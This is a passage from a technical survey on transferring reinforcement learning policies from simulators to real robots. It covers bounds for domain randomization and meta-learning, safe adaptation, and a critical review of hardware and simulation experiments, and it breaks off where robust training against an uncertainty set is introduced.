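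Chen and colleagues' second counterexample shows that a large set of simulators can cause a loss of order $H$ even if the agent can undo every mistake. For an episode of 100 steps, it has 405 simulators and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives less than 1/4 in 404 of the simulators and a reward of 1 in the last. Trying it once loses more than 1/4 in each of the 404, more than 101 in total, and can gain at most 50 in the last. The policy with the highest average return therefore never tries it. If the last simulator is the real one, that policy gets a return of 50 when 100 was possible. The two actions can be described with a few numbers, so a simple structure doesn't prevent the problem.

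Hu and colleagues object that in continuous domains, randomization hardly ever has a constant probability of drawing a simulator very close to the real one. They therefore study training that minimises the largest loss over all the simulators instead of the average loss. This removes the division by $p_\epsilon$, because if some policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator, including the real one, then the policy with the smallest worst-case loss does too. The factor $M$ in Chen and colleagues' finite case likewise comes from averaging, not from the difficulty of recognising the simulator.

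Hu and colleagues' theorem covers continuous systems that the agent observes only partly. The next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, the sensors give noisy linear readings, and the cost is quadratic. The transfer loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\delta_{\mathcal E}H}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta_{\mathcal E}$ measures the complexity of the set of simulators. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the loss can't grow much more slowly with $H$.

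With partial observations, the agent may need its whole history to estimate the state. $\delta_{\mathcal E}$ could then grow in proportion to $H$, which would make the bound useless. Hu and colleagues show that in a stable system only the recent history matters, because the influence of old observations fades. Dropping the older history reduces $\delta_{\mathcal E}$ to a power of $\log H$.

The theorem applies only if the real system is in the set and its state settles down when the agent does nothing. This rules out balancing a pole, because the pole falls over when left alone. The paper gives no bound for a real system outside the set.

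### Fitting the randomization to recorded data

Recordings from the real system can also raise the probability of drawing a simulator close to it. *Offline domain randomization* first fits a distribution over simulator parameters to the recordings, then trains a policy on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. Fickinger and colleagues give it what they describe as its first theoretical guarantees. They fit a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ by maximising

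$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for the parameters of a simulator and the sum runs over $N$ recorded transitions.

If the real system is a simulator with parameters $\xi^*$, then as $N$ grows the fitted mean converges to $\xi^*$ and the covariance shrinks to zero. Eventually the fitted distribution puts more than half its probability within any given tolerance of the real parameters. The averaging argument also works for unequal probabilities, with $1/p_\epsilon$ in place of $M$, so in the example with five parameters the factor of 100,000 would fall to less than 2. Fickinger and colleagues don't say how many recordings this takes, since their convergence theorems give no rate.

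The theorems depend on three conditions that an engineer should check:

- **Smooth parameters.** The transition probabilities must change continuously with the parameters. Contact makes motion jump as the state changes, but Fickinger and colleagues expect small changes in mass or friction to have small effects on the probabilities.
- **No impossible recordings.** Every recorded transition must have at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution. Noiseless simulators fail this condition, because a distribution concentrated on 1 cm pushes gives a recorded 2 cm push probability zero. Even ordinary Gaussian noise fails it, so Fickinger and colleagues prove a version of the basic convergence result that allows very small probabilities if they are rare enough.
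- **Informative data.** Only the true parameters may reproduce the real transitions at the recorded states and actions.

If the data aren't informative enough, the fit converges to a set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well. For example, if the block never passes 6 cm in the recordings, the short-track simulator fits them as well as the correct one does. Fickinger and colleagues can't bound the size of this set without further assumptions, so a fitted distribution can be narrow and still be centred on the wrong parameters.

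If the real system is outside the family of simulators, the fit still converges to the distributions that make real transitions most likely. Let $q$ be the mixture of transition functions that the fitted distribution produces, and let $\Delta$ be its largest total variation distance from the real transitions. For a policy $\pi$, Fickinger and colleagues' proof gives

$$L_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le L_{q}(\pi)+2H^2\Delta,$$

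where $L_q(\pi)$ is how far $\pi$ falls short of the best policy in the mixture. The theorem as printed has $4H^2\Delta$, which is also true but weaker.

Training with domain randomization may not make $L_q$ small, because it draws one simulator per episode, whereas the mixture $q$ draws a new one at every step. This difference vanishes if the fitted covariance shrinks to zero, but the covariance may stay above zero if the simulator family doesn't contain the real system. The earlier pair of spring simulators, one that never jams and one that always does, is an extreme case. Their per-step mixture matches the real system exactly, so $\Delta=0$, but training with one draw per episode selects a policy that falls short of the best by about 32. The theorem still holds, because $L_q$ is also about 32. The engineer would have to train in the per-step mixture to make $L_q$ small.

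### How much perfect knowledge of the tasks can help

Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, treat Chen and colleagues' analysis as a theory of meta-learning and look for its limits. They assume perfect training, so the agent knows all $M$ tasks exactly. It then faces one of them, without knowing which, for $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, and keeps what it learns between episodes. The *test-time regret* is the total reward it loses over those episodes compared with the best policy for that task.

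Every episode starts afresh, so an irreversible mistake affects at most one episode. Mutti and Tamar can therefore replace the condition on $D$ with a milder one, which requires that for each state in each task, some policy reaches that state within half an episode on average.

Without separation, the regret still grows like $\sqrt n$ in the worst case, the same rate as for an agent that has had no training at all. With separation, Chen and colleagues' method of testing simulators in pairs has a regret on the order of $HM^2\log(Mn)/\delta^4$, up to further logarithms. Mutti and Tamar prove that any algorithm with such slow growth in $n$ must have a regret of at least the order of

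$$\frac{HM\log n}{\delta}.$$

So even after perfect training, the agent loses reward in proportion to the number of tasks. In the example behind the proof, each task has a best policy that is only slightly better than many others, so trying those policies reveals little about the task. The agent does better by visiting special states that reveal the task, but these visits sacrifice reward, and it needs about as many of them as there are tasks. The proof covers only values of $n$ between $M-1$ and some fixed limit, so it is stronger evidence for the factor $M$ than for the exact growth with $n$.

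Separation only requires that each pair of tasks differ in some way. Mutti and Tamar show that regret falls sharply if a single test can rule out many tasks. The last column gives the main factor in the regret bound for 100 tasks.

| Structure of the tasks | Factor in the regret bound | Example with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any two tasks differ somewhere | $M^2$ | 10,000 |
| $K$ clusters of at most $N$ tasks | $K^2+N^2$ | 425, for 5 clusters of 20 |
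| Every test rules out at least 40 percent of the remaining tasks | $\log M/\log(1/0.6)$ | 9 |
| $I$ policies reveal the task between them | $I$ | 1, if a single policy is enough |

Their example of a revealing policy is lighting a torch before crossing unknown terrain in the dark. In the block example, a single push reveals the push distance, however many distances the engineer has simulated. Physical parameters such as friction and mass often affect everything the robot does, so most robot tasks are probably closer to the last two rows than to the first.

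All of these results assume the real task is on the list. The pairwise method always ends with exactly one task, even if every task on the list is wrong. Suppose again that the list contains push distances of 1 cm and 3 cm and the real push is 2 cm. The observed move is impossible in both simulators, and the rule then discards whichever it drew second. If it keeps the 3 cm simulator, it may choose the policy that pushes twice and waits. This leaves the real block at 4 cm and loses the full 7 points in every later episode.

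### A starting policy learned from many tasks

An agent that keeps learning on the real system doesn't have to identify that system from a list of candidates. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) study this approach in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They consider *constrained* MDPs, in which the agent must maximise reward while keeping the expected totals of certain costs, such as damage, below set limits. Tasks arrive one at a time, and on each one an existing algorithm, CRPO, makes $m$ updates to an initial policy $\pi_0$. Each update raises the reward if the policy is within its limits, and otherwise lowers a cost that is over its limit. After each task, a second algorithm adjusts the initial policy and the step size $\alpha$ for the next one.

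For a single task with best policy $\pi^*$, the same bound limits both the shortfall in reward and the amount by which the final policy exceeds a cost limit:

$$\frac{2}{\alpha m}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]+\frac{4\alpha\,c_{\max}^2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

The expectation is over the states that $\pi^*$ visits, $c_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost per step, and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The initial policy matters only through its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the best policy. If the tasks have similar best policies, one starting policy can be close to all of them. Khattar and colleagues measure this by

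$$B^2=\min_{\pi_0}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. They call this quantity task similarity, although a smaller value means more similar tasks.

If the agent learned the true best policy after each task, the average shortfall and the average violation over the $T$ tasks would both be at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+B^2}.$$

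In practice, the agent has only the policy that CRPO found, plus the data it logged along the way. Khattar and colleagues use these to estimate the divergence, with an existing method called DualDICE that works out from logged data how often a policy visits each state. The estimate can be wrong because the learned policy isn't the best one, because it visits different states from the best one, or because DualDICE itself makes an error. If $e_t$ bounds the total error for task $t$, the bound becomes

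$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t+B^2}.$$

The table shows the outer square root for $B^2=0.1$. Since the formulas leave out constants, only the changes within a column mean anything.

| Tasks $T$ | True best policies known | Estimates with no error | Estimates with average error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
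| Unlimited | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

More tasks lower the bound at first, but not below a level set by the differences between tasks and the average estimation error. More updates per task lower the whole bound. They also reduce the part of the error that comes from imperfect policies, but not the error of DualDICE.

For tasks that drift over time, Khattar and colleagues also adapt the starting policy and step size as the tasks change. Their bound includes a term for how far the best starting policy moves from task to task, so the bound is tighter when that policy changes gradually than when it jumps.

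In simulated tests, this method reached higher rewards with fewer violations than simpler ways of choosing a starting policy. Averaging the policies from earlier tasks did poorly even when the tasks were very similar, possibly because the tasks interfered with one another.

### When the real system is the odd one out

Khattar and colleagues don't assume that the real system is one of the training tasks or a combination of them. If the real system is unlike those tasks, the bound for a single task still holds, but starting with the meta-learned policy may be worse than starting without it.

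For a rough idea of the size of this effect in the spring task, suppose that shoving firmly is best in nine of ten training simulators and shoving gently is best in the tenth. The best starting policy then shoves firmly 90 percent of the time, and $B^2$ is about 0.33. With the step size set for this value, the bound for a task whose best policy has divergence $k$ from the starting policy is proportional to $k/B+B$. If the real system is like the nine, the bound is about 2.2 times smaller than for an agent that starts by choosing between the two shoves at random. If it is like the tenth, the bound is about 2.8 times larger. If none of the training simulators includes jams, the starting policy shoves gently even less often, and the bound for a real system with jams is even larger.

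The divergence would be infinite if the starting policy never took the best action. To prevent this, Khattar and colleagues require the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state. This is awkward for a method meant to be safe, because dangerous actions must also get that minimum probability.

The bound also takes many updates to become small. With ten states, two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and a divergence of 0.33, it takes about two million updates to bring the bound down to 10, when the largest possible return is 100. The calculation also assumes that the algorithm knows the exact long-run value of every action at each update, but on a real system it would have to estimate these values. As with Chen and colleagues' theorems, the bound is useful for how it changes with the tasks, not for its value.

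### Staying safe while adapting

Khattar and colleagues bound the average constraint violation across tasks, and only for the policy CRPO returns at the end of each task. Accidents can still happen, because a task whose final policy is well within its constraint can offset one whose final policy violates it, and the policies the agent tries while learning may be worse than the final one.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prove the stronger property that the policy satisfies its safety constraints at every step of adaptation. They compute each adapted policy from an explicit formula instead of a long search, and the formula guarantees that each update improves the policy and keeps it within the constraints. During meta-training, they also apply the constraints to the starting policy. They prove a lower bound on the adapted policies' reward relative to the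 best possible policies. In simulated locomotion and navigation tasks, their method trained up to 70 percent faster and adapted up to 50 percent faster than existing safe meta-learning methods.

No such guarantee can cover an arbitrary real system, because the agent has to run its first policy before it has any real data. That policy is safe only if the conditions that made it safe in training also hold in reality. In the spring task, a starting policy trained in simulators without jams could break the real block on its first shove, before any safe update. Constrained problems also usually limit an expected cost, so a policy can stay within the limit and still occasionally cause an accident.

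More recent work tries to account for the agent's uncertainty about the task. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) gives an algorithm with a safety guarantee on the test task. In gridworld navigation, the algorithm earned more reward than earlier safe methods. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, judge safety by the physical state together with the agent's *belief*, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible tasks. They learn a function that gives the probability of staying out of unsafe regions forever, and use it to block risky actions. A position that is safe for an agent that knows the floor is rough can therefore be unsafe for one that thinks it may be icy. But the agent assigns probability only to tasks it considers possible. If none of those tasks includes the jam,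 the computed risk of a firm shove is zero, however uncertain the agent is about everything else.

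## Experiments on meta-learning for transfer to real systems

A meta-learned policy can do well on a robot for reasons unrelated to adaptation. It may have had better simulators, more real data or more tuning than the policies it competes with. A fair test keeps all of these equal, and counts any robot trials that went into tuning as real data. It also needs four baselines, each of which rules out a different explanation for a good result:

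| Baseline | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Randomization without memory | One fixed way of acting would have been enough |
| Randomization with memory | An ordinary policy with memory would have adapted just as well |
| System identification | Correcting the simulator with the same real data would have worked just as well |
| Plain fine-tuning | Any reasonable starting policy would have improved as much with the same real data |

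In many papers, a policy with memory counts as meta-learned if it was trained on randomized simulators. For those papers, the comparison with a memoryless policy matters most.

The task must also be hard enough that adaptation could improve performance. The simulator-trained walking policy in He and Xu's survey already worked on the hardware, so walking on flat ground would be a poor test of adaptation. Many studies use a second simulator in place of the real system. This makes large tests easier to run, but the second simulator differs from the training simulators only in ways the researchers chose.

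### A starting policy for quick learning

Arndt, Hazara and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation*, trained a robot arm to hit a hockey puck to a target without knowing the friction. For each shot, the policy picks two numbers, which roughly set the angle and strength of the hit. A separate network turns them into a full swing. After every 16 shots, a gradient step makes the choices with above-average rewards more likely:

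$$\theta_n=\theta_{n-1}+\frac{\alpha}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\bar r_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_k\mid g_k)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size, $g_k$ for the target of shot $k$, $z_k$ for the two chosen numbers and $\bar r_k$ for the reward, rescaled to average zero over the 16 shots.

Domain randomization and meta-learning choose the starting parameters $\theta_0$ differently. If $J_m$ is the return in simulator $m$, their objectives are

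$$\text{randomization: }\max_{\theta_0}\mathbb{E}_m\big[J_m(\theta_0)\big],\qquad\text{meta-learning: }\max_{\theta_0}\mathbb{E}_m\big[J_m(\theta_N)\big]$$

Randomization trains a policy to do well immediately, while meta-learning trains it to do well after $N$ updates. Arndt and colleagues used $N=3$ and a procedure similar to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 method that computes how changing $\theta_0$ would affect the result of all the updates.

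The tests on the real arm used a slippery puck and one with more friction, with three runs for each. Every run had four updates, or 64 shots. Before any update, the policy trained with plain randomization did better than the meta-learned one, as one would expect from their training objectives. With the slippery puck, fine-tuning improved the randomization policy at first but later made it worse. With the other puck, that policy never improved, and the researchers had to stop one run because the swings became unsuitable. The meta-learned policy either kept improving or levelled off with both pucks.

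The experiment compares meta-learning directly with plain fine-tuning, but not quite on equal terms. Both policies used a step size of about 0.02, which meta-training had selected for the meta-learned policy. A smaller step might have kept the other policy stable. Arndt and colleagues also didn't test system identification, which could work well here because the task depends so heavily on friction.

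Further tests in simulation used 25 repetitions for each of four friction settings. During training, the friction in one direction was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the friction in the other, but in two of the test settings, one was four times the other. The meta-learned policy overtook the fine-tuned one in all four settings, so some of its advantage carried over to friction outside the training range.

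### Adapting a model at every step

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used gradient steps to adapt a transition model instead of a policy. At each time step $t$, their algorithm updates the model's parameters using the last $M$ transitions:

$$\theta'_t=\theta+\psi\,\nabla_\theta\frac1M\sum_{i=t-M}^{t-1}\log P_\theta(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$$

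A planner uses the updated model to choose the next action, and then the parameters return to $\theta$. Meta-training optimizes $\theta$ and the step size $\psi$ so that the updated model predicts the next few transitions well. The model therefore only has to be accurate for the robot's current situation.

Some simulated tests disabled a joint on a two-legged runner or a leg on a four-legged robot. In some of these, the disabled part had always worked during training. Another test used a hill steeper than any training slope. The baselines were an ordinary model and the same model fine-tuned with a gradient update at every step. The meta-learned approach did better than both in every test. In two tests where the dynamics kept changing or changed suddenly, it also beat a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment.

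It also needed less training data than methods that learn a policy directly, though probably not by the factor of 1,000 given in the paper. The paper's own figures, 1.5 to 3 hours against about two days, imply a factor of 16 to 32. Much of this saving comes from learning a model, with or without meta-learning.

Nagabandi and colleagues then tested the method on a small six-legged robot. The training data came from the robot itself, about 30 minutes each on carpet, styrofoam and turf, so this was not a transfer from simulation. On these terrains adaptation made no clear difference. Over twelve combinations of terrain and path, the adaptive model followed the path more closely in five and the ordinary model in six, with one tie. The adaptive model clearly did better than both the ordinary and the fine-tuned model in conditions that had not occurred in training, when the robot lost a leg, climbed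 a slope, pulled a load or had a faulty estimate of its position.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

A recurrent network carries an internal memory from one step to the next, so a policy can adapt without changing its parameters. OpenAI used this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), which trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a cube with a human-like robot hand. Since nobody could model the cube accurately, the researchers relied on very wide randomization, which a program widened automatically:

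1. Training starts in a single simulator, with parameters calibrated to the real hand.
2. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the end of its current range, draws the others at random and records the policy's score.
3. If the average score is high enough, the program extends the range at that end. If it is too low, the program shortens the range.

The researchers first tested this on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to a series of orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a time-out. The real figures are averages over ten trials, with standard errors:

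| Randomization ranges | Simulated successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Widened automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

With equal training time, the automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones. The two policies scored about the same in simulation, but the performance gap was 39.8 with hand-set ranges and 27.2 with automatic ones. Hand-set ranges had worked better in an earlier project, where the policy averaged 18.8 successes, but after changes to the hand and the simulator the same policy averaged only 4.0. Automatic widening therefore saves engineers from retuning the ranges after each change.

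Solving a fully scrambled cube takes 43 successful turns and flips. The best policy averaged 26.8 and completed all 43 in two of ten trials when sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. It never completed all 43 with cameras alone. Training this policy took about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

All the policies in these comparisons had memory. The hardware results therefore show that wide randomization helps, but not whether the policies adapted or whether memoryless ones would have done worse.

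The direct evidence of adaptation comes from simulation. Over 10,000 simulated trials, later flips of the cube took around four seconds, and the first took about 1.6 seconds longer. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory mid-trial, the next flips slowed and then sped up again. This slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start because the cube was already well placed in the hand, so part of the 1.6-second difference reflects awkward starting positions rather than learning. When the researchers disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never fully recovered.

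They also trained a small network to predict the simulator's parameters from the policy's memory. It correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80 percent of the time. For mass, its accuracy was only 50 to 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, possibly because mass matters less for turning a cube.

The researchers put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained on these conditions and still completed several turns and flips, but the paper gives no success rates.

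### When memory makes transfer worse

In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) trained policies with and without memory and compared them on a real Sawyer arm, a comparison missing from the cube study. Both kinds of policy used the same core network and learning algorithm. In the reaching task, the arm moves to a point above a table, and in the pushing task, it pushes a small box to a target.

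They also compared several ways of varying the simulator. Ordinary domain randomization drew 56 parameters for reaching and 67 for pushing. *Random force injection* kept the parameters fixed and instead applied random forces to the robot and objects at every step. These are the success rates on the real arm, in percent, each from 21 runs:

| Simulator during training | Reaching, no memory | Reaching, memory | Pushing, no memory | Pushing, memory |
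|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 19 | 0 | 19 | 10 |
| Randomized parameters | 62 | 14 | 33 | 33 |
| Random forces | 86 | 10 | 81 | 38 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71 | 29 | 38 | 14 |

Random forces did at least as well as full randomization and took a few hours to tune, compared with several days for the randomized parameters. They did not always earn the highest return, however, so their advantage is less certain than it appears from the success rates. In a third task, sliding an object across a tilting plate, no method worked well. Random forces succeeded in one of seven runs, and the object fell off in four.

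Memory lowered the success rate in seven of the eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. The comparisons with randomized parameters test adaptation better than those with random forces. Randomized parameters stay fixed for a whole episode, so memory should be useful, whereas random forces change at every step and leave a policy nothing lasting to identify, so memory could hardly help. With randomized parameters, memory lowered success from 62 to 14 percent in reaching and left it unchanged in pushing.

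The simulated scores help separate poor training from poor transfer. In reaching, the policies with memory succeeded at least 99 percent of the time in simulation, so they failed on the real arm because of poor transfer. In pushing, those trained with any kind of variation succeeded only 33 percent of the time even in simulation. They had not learned the task properly, so the hardware results are weak evidence about adaptation.

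Valassakis and colleagues also tested two methods that estimate the simulator's dynamics explicitly. UPOSI performs system identification during the run, using a network that estimates the parameters from recent motion and passes them to the policy. It never succeeded at reaching, even in simulation, and its pushing policy was too dangerous to test fully on the arm. In EPI, a separate policy first makes some exploratory movements, and a network summarises what happened as a list of numbers. EPI succeeded at reaching 97 percent of the time in simulation but only 5 percent on the arm. At pushing, it succeeded 38 percent of the time on the arm, about the same as ordinary randomization.

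Parameters can be hard to estimate from motion because different parameters can produce the same motion. Even in simulation, UPOSI's estimates were off by an average of 11 to 13 percent of the parameters' range. On a real system, there may be no simulator parameters that reproduce the motion, and the estimate can then lead the policy to choose poor actions.

These results don't necessarily contradict the cube study. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes, which lasted six to eight seconds, were too short for adaptation. The simulated hand in the cube study kept getting faster over its first few flips, each of which took four seconds or more. Valassakis and colleagues also deliberately limited their tuning, whereas OpenAI trained and modified its policies for months. So memory may help in long tasks with a very large training effort, but an engineer can't assume that it improves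 transfer.

### Policies trained on models learned from logged data

Engineers who have recordings but no simulator can fit several models to the recordings and train a policy with memory on all of them, as they would with randomized simulators. The models' predictions agree where data is plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere, so the policy learns several ways to act in unfamiliar states and can choose between them based on what it observes.

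MAPLE, introduced by Chen, Yu and colleagues in *Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning* (2021), is a version of this method that trains 20 models, keeps 14 and draws one at random for each simulated run. Runs last only ten steps, and the reward includes a penalty wherever the predictions are uncertain. In all the tests, the policy was deployed in a standard simulator of the same kind that had produced the data.

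For a fair comparison, Chen, Yu and colleagues gave MOPO, an earlier method without memory, the same number of models, run length and penalty as MAPLE. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, MAPLE averaged 50.1 over twelve data sets and this version of MOPO averaged 34.2. MAPLE scored higher on eleven of the data sets and tied on the other. This is good evidence that adaptation helped, but CQL, a cautious method that uses no transition model, had a higher average than MAPLE on the same data, at 52.4.

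Using more models helped MAPLE, whose average rose to 61.3 with 200 models and runs of 20 steps, though training took ten times as long. On one data set, the researchers varied the number of models and the length of the runs separately. With 50 models, increasing the run length from 10 to 40 steps made the policy worse than ordinary MOPO, but performance recovered with 200 models. The reward per step inside the models hardly changed when the policy got worse with 50 models, so an engineer looking only at the models would not have noticed the decline.

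Chen, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of models may not cover the real system, and they suspect this explains the weak results on Hopper, an unstable one-legged robot. Their models differ mainly in their random starting weights, so many new models will resemble the old ones. Training more of them is therefore an inefficient way to cover new possibilities.

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Rehearsing*, generate different models on purpose, and can do so without any recordings. Their method, ReDM, needs only the reward function and the rule for ending an episode. It alternates between training a policy with memory on the current set and adding a new model $M$ that maximises

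$$\mathbb{E}\big[-r_c(s')+\lambda\,r_e(s')\big]$$

The term $r_c(s')$ is the reward the current policy would collect from the next state $s'$, and it steers the new model toward dynamics the policy handles badly. The term $r_e(s')$ is the best return among a set of random trial runs from $s'$, and it keeps the model from making the task impossible. In a test on a simulated pendulum, leaving out either term prevented the method from finding a useful policy.

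To check coverage, Jia and colleagues recorded the smallest error that any of their models made on each transition from the target simulator. The average of these errors fell as they added models, but this is weak evidence because adding models can never raise the average for a fixed set of transitions. The average was also lower than for a set of randomly generated models, which is better evidence that ReDM covers the target more efficiently.

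Even a very low error would not show that any one model is right, since a different model may be best for each transition. On the half-smooth, half-rough track from earlier, the two simulators would have a combined error of zero, although neither is accurate over the whole track. The policy would still have to identify which one is accurate at each point.

With no recordings at all, ReDM clearly beat a random policy on three simple tasks, which is a low bar. The more useful tests gave it 200 or 5,000 transitions recorded from random behaviour. The table compares it with the best of five existing methods, which include MAPLE, MOPO and CQL:

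| Simulated robot | Transitions | ReDM | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,000 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| Hopper | 200 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| Hopper | 5,000 | 31.4 | 13.8 |

On Hopper, ReDM did better with 200 transitions than the others did with 5,000. On HalfCheetah, a running figure, 200 transitions were too few for any of the methods. Jia and colleagues also trained policies on the full normal-gravity data sets from D4RL, a public benchmark, and ran them at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times normal gravity. ReDM had the highest average score there too.

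### Latent contexts in recent work

Other methods summarise recent experience as a short list of numbers $z$, the *latent context*, and give it to the policy along with the state. The numbers need not correspond to physical parameters such as friction. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) uses the uncertainty in $z$ to decide how cautious the policy should be.

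Their networks predict a whole distribution of future costs, such as damage, not just the average. Early on, when the estimate of $z$ is poor, the policy acts on the average of the worst part of that distribution. As it collects more data, this average covers more of the distribution and the policy becomes less cautious. The researchers set this schedule in advance by measuring in simulation how quickly the estimate improves.

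Han and Feng trained in 2,048 simulated environments and tested in 64 others, so "deployment" in this paper means another simulation. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, ordinary domain randomization earned a reward of 83.2 but had a cost of 35.9. Han and Feng's method earned 49.6 with a cost of 8.9. SPiDR, a cautious method that does not adapt, earned 43.4 with a cost of 11.2. Adaptation therefore did slightly better than fixed caution on both reward and cost, but it earned about 40 percent less reward than randomization while staying within the limit.

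When the researchers removed the extra caution, costs started above the limit and fell as data came in, which suggests that the latent context helps. But none of the main baselines had memory, so we can't tell whether an ordinary recurrent policy would have done as well. The safety argument assumes that the real system lies within the range of training environments, but costs stayed below the limit even in tests with mild, medium and large departures from that range.

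Da, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adaptation of Foundation Policies for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, adapt a policy that has already learned a range of skills from simulated recordings. Each value of $z$ selects a skill. For a new task, their method Found-adapt looks for the skill direction that best explains the rewards in simulated and target data:

$$\min_z\;\|\Phi_{\text{sim}}z-r_{\text{sim}}\|^2+\lambda\,\|\Phi_{\text{target}}z-r_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

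Each row of a matrix $\Phi$ describes how one recorded transition changed the state, and $r$ lists the rewards. The weight $\lambda$ is above 1 because there is less target data. With 10,000 simulated transitions and 100 from the target, $\lambda$ would have to be around 100 for the two datasets to count about equally. A small network then adjusts $z$ further, while the policy stays fixed.

Da, Kutralingam and colleagues report better transfer in several locomotion tasks with varied dynamics. Solving for $z$ takes far less computation than retraining a policy, but the robot can only use skills it already has. In the spring task, Found-adapt could switch from firm to gentle shoves only if the simulated recordings included gentle shoves.

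### Learning what to simulate

Meta-learning can also select the training data. *Active Generative Simulation* (Ma, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) combines ten real demonstrations per task with many simulated ones to train a robot arm. Its method, MetaGenSim, trains a network that gives each simulated example a weight. A trial policy learns from the weighted examples, and the method adjusts the weights to reduce that policy's errors on held-out real demonstrations. The simulator then generates new data similar to the examples with high weights.

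The researchers tested four tasks on the real arm, such as stacking cubes and hanging up a mug, with 20 trials each. The policies completed this many of the 80 trials:

| Training data | Completed trials |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 26 |
| Real demonstrations and evenly varied simulated data | 23 |
| Real demonstrations and the best selection from existing simulated data | 33 |
| Real demonstrations and MetaGenSim's data | 58 |

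The hardware result is strong because all of these policies had the same ten real demonstrations per task. MetaGenSim also matched a simulator that experts had aligned by hand, so it can save engineering time.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about errors in transition functions. The simulator varied the camera angle, table colour, object positions and type of task, but not friction or mass. The policies also learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning.

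### Where meta-learning helped

No study included all four baselines in a hardware test, and several of the clearest gains come from simulators:

| Study | Target system | What meta-learning improved on | Conditions outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arndt and colleagues | Hardware | Fine-tuning a randomized policy | Very uneven friction, in simulation only |
| Nagabandi and colleagues | Hardware, also used for training | Ordinary and fine-tuned models | Missing leg, slopes, loads |
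| *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* | Hardware | No test against a memoryless policy | Glove, tied fingers; no success rates |
| Valassakis and colleagues | Hardware | Nothing consistent; memory usually did worse | The real arm itself |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues | Simulator | The same kind of models without adaptation | States missing from the recordings |
| Jia and colleagues | Simulator | Existing methods with little data | Gravity 0.5 and 1.5 times normal |
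| Han and Feng | Simulator | Fixed caution | Three degrees of departure |
| Ma and colleagues | Hardware | Untargeted simulated data | Real scenes |

The best example of a saving in target data is ReDM's result on Hopper, where it performed better with 200 transitions than other methods did with 5,000. The hardware studies mostly show better performance from the same amount of data, and don't measure how much more data the baselines would have needed to match it.

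Hardware experiments provide stronger evidence for gradient-based adaptation than for memory-based adaptation. Meta-learning outperformed plain fine-tuning in both the puck and six-legged robot experiments, although only the puck policy was trained in a simulator. Neither study compared its method with system identification (fitting a simulator to the same real data), which might have done as well or better.

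The six-legged robot was tested furthest outside its training conditions. Losing a leg changes the dynamics in a way that no training terrain did, but the effect is immediately visible in the robot's motion, and a bad step does no lasting harm.

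## Training against the worst plausible model

Adaptation comes too late if the first mistake breaks the robot. *Robust* training instead accounts for model error before deployment by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return across the models that the engineer considers plausible.

### The robust objective

The plausible models form an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$. Engineers usually build it from an offline model $\hat P$, a distance $D$ such as L1 or Kullback-Leibler, and a radius $\rho$:

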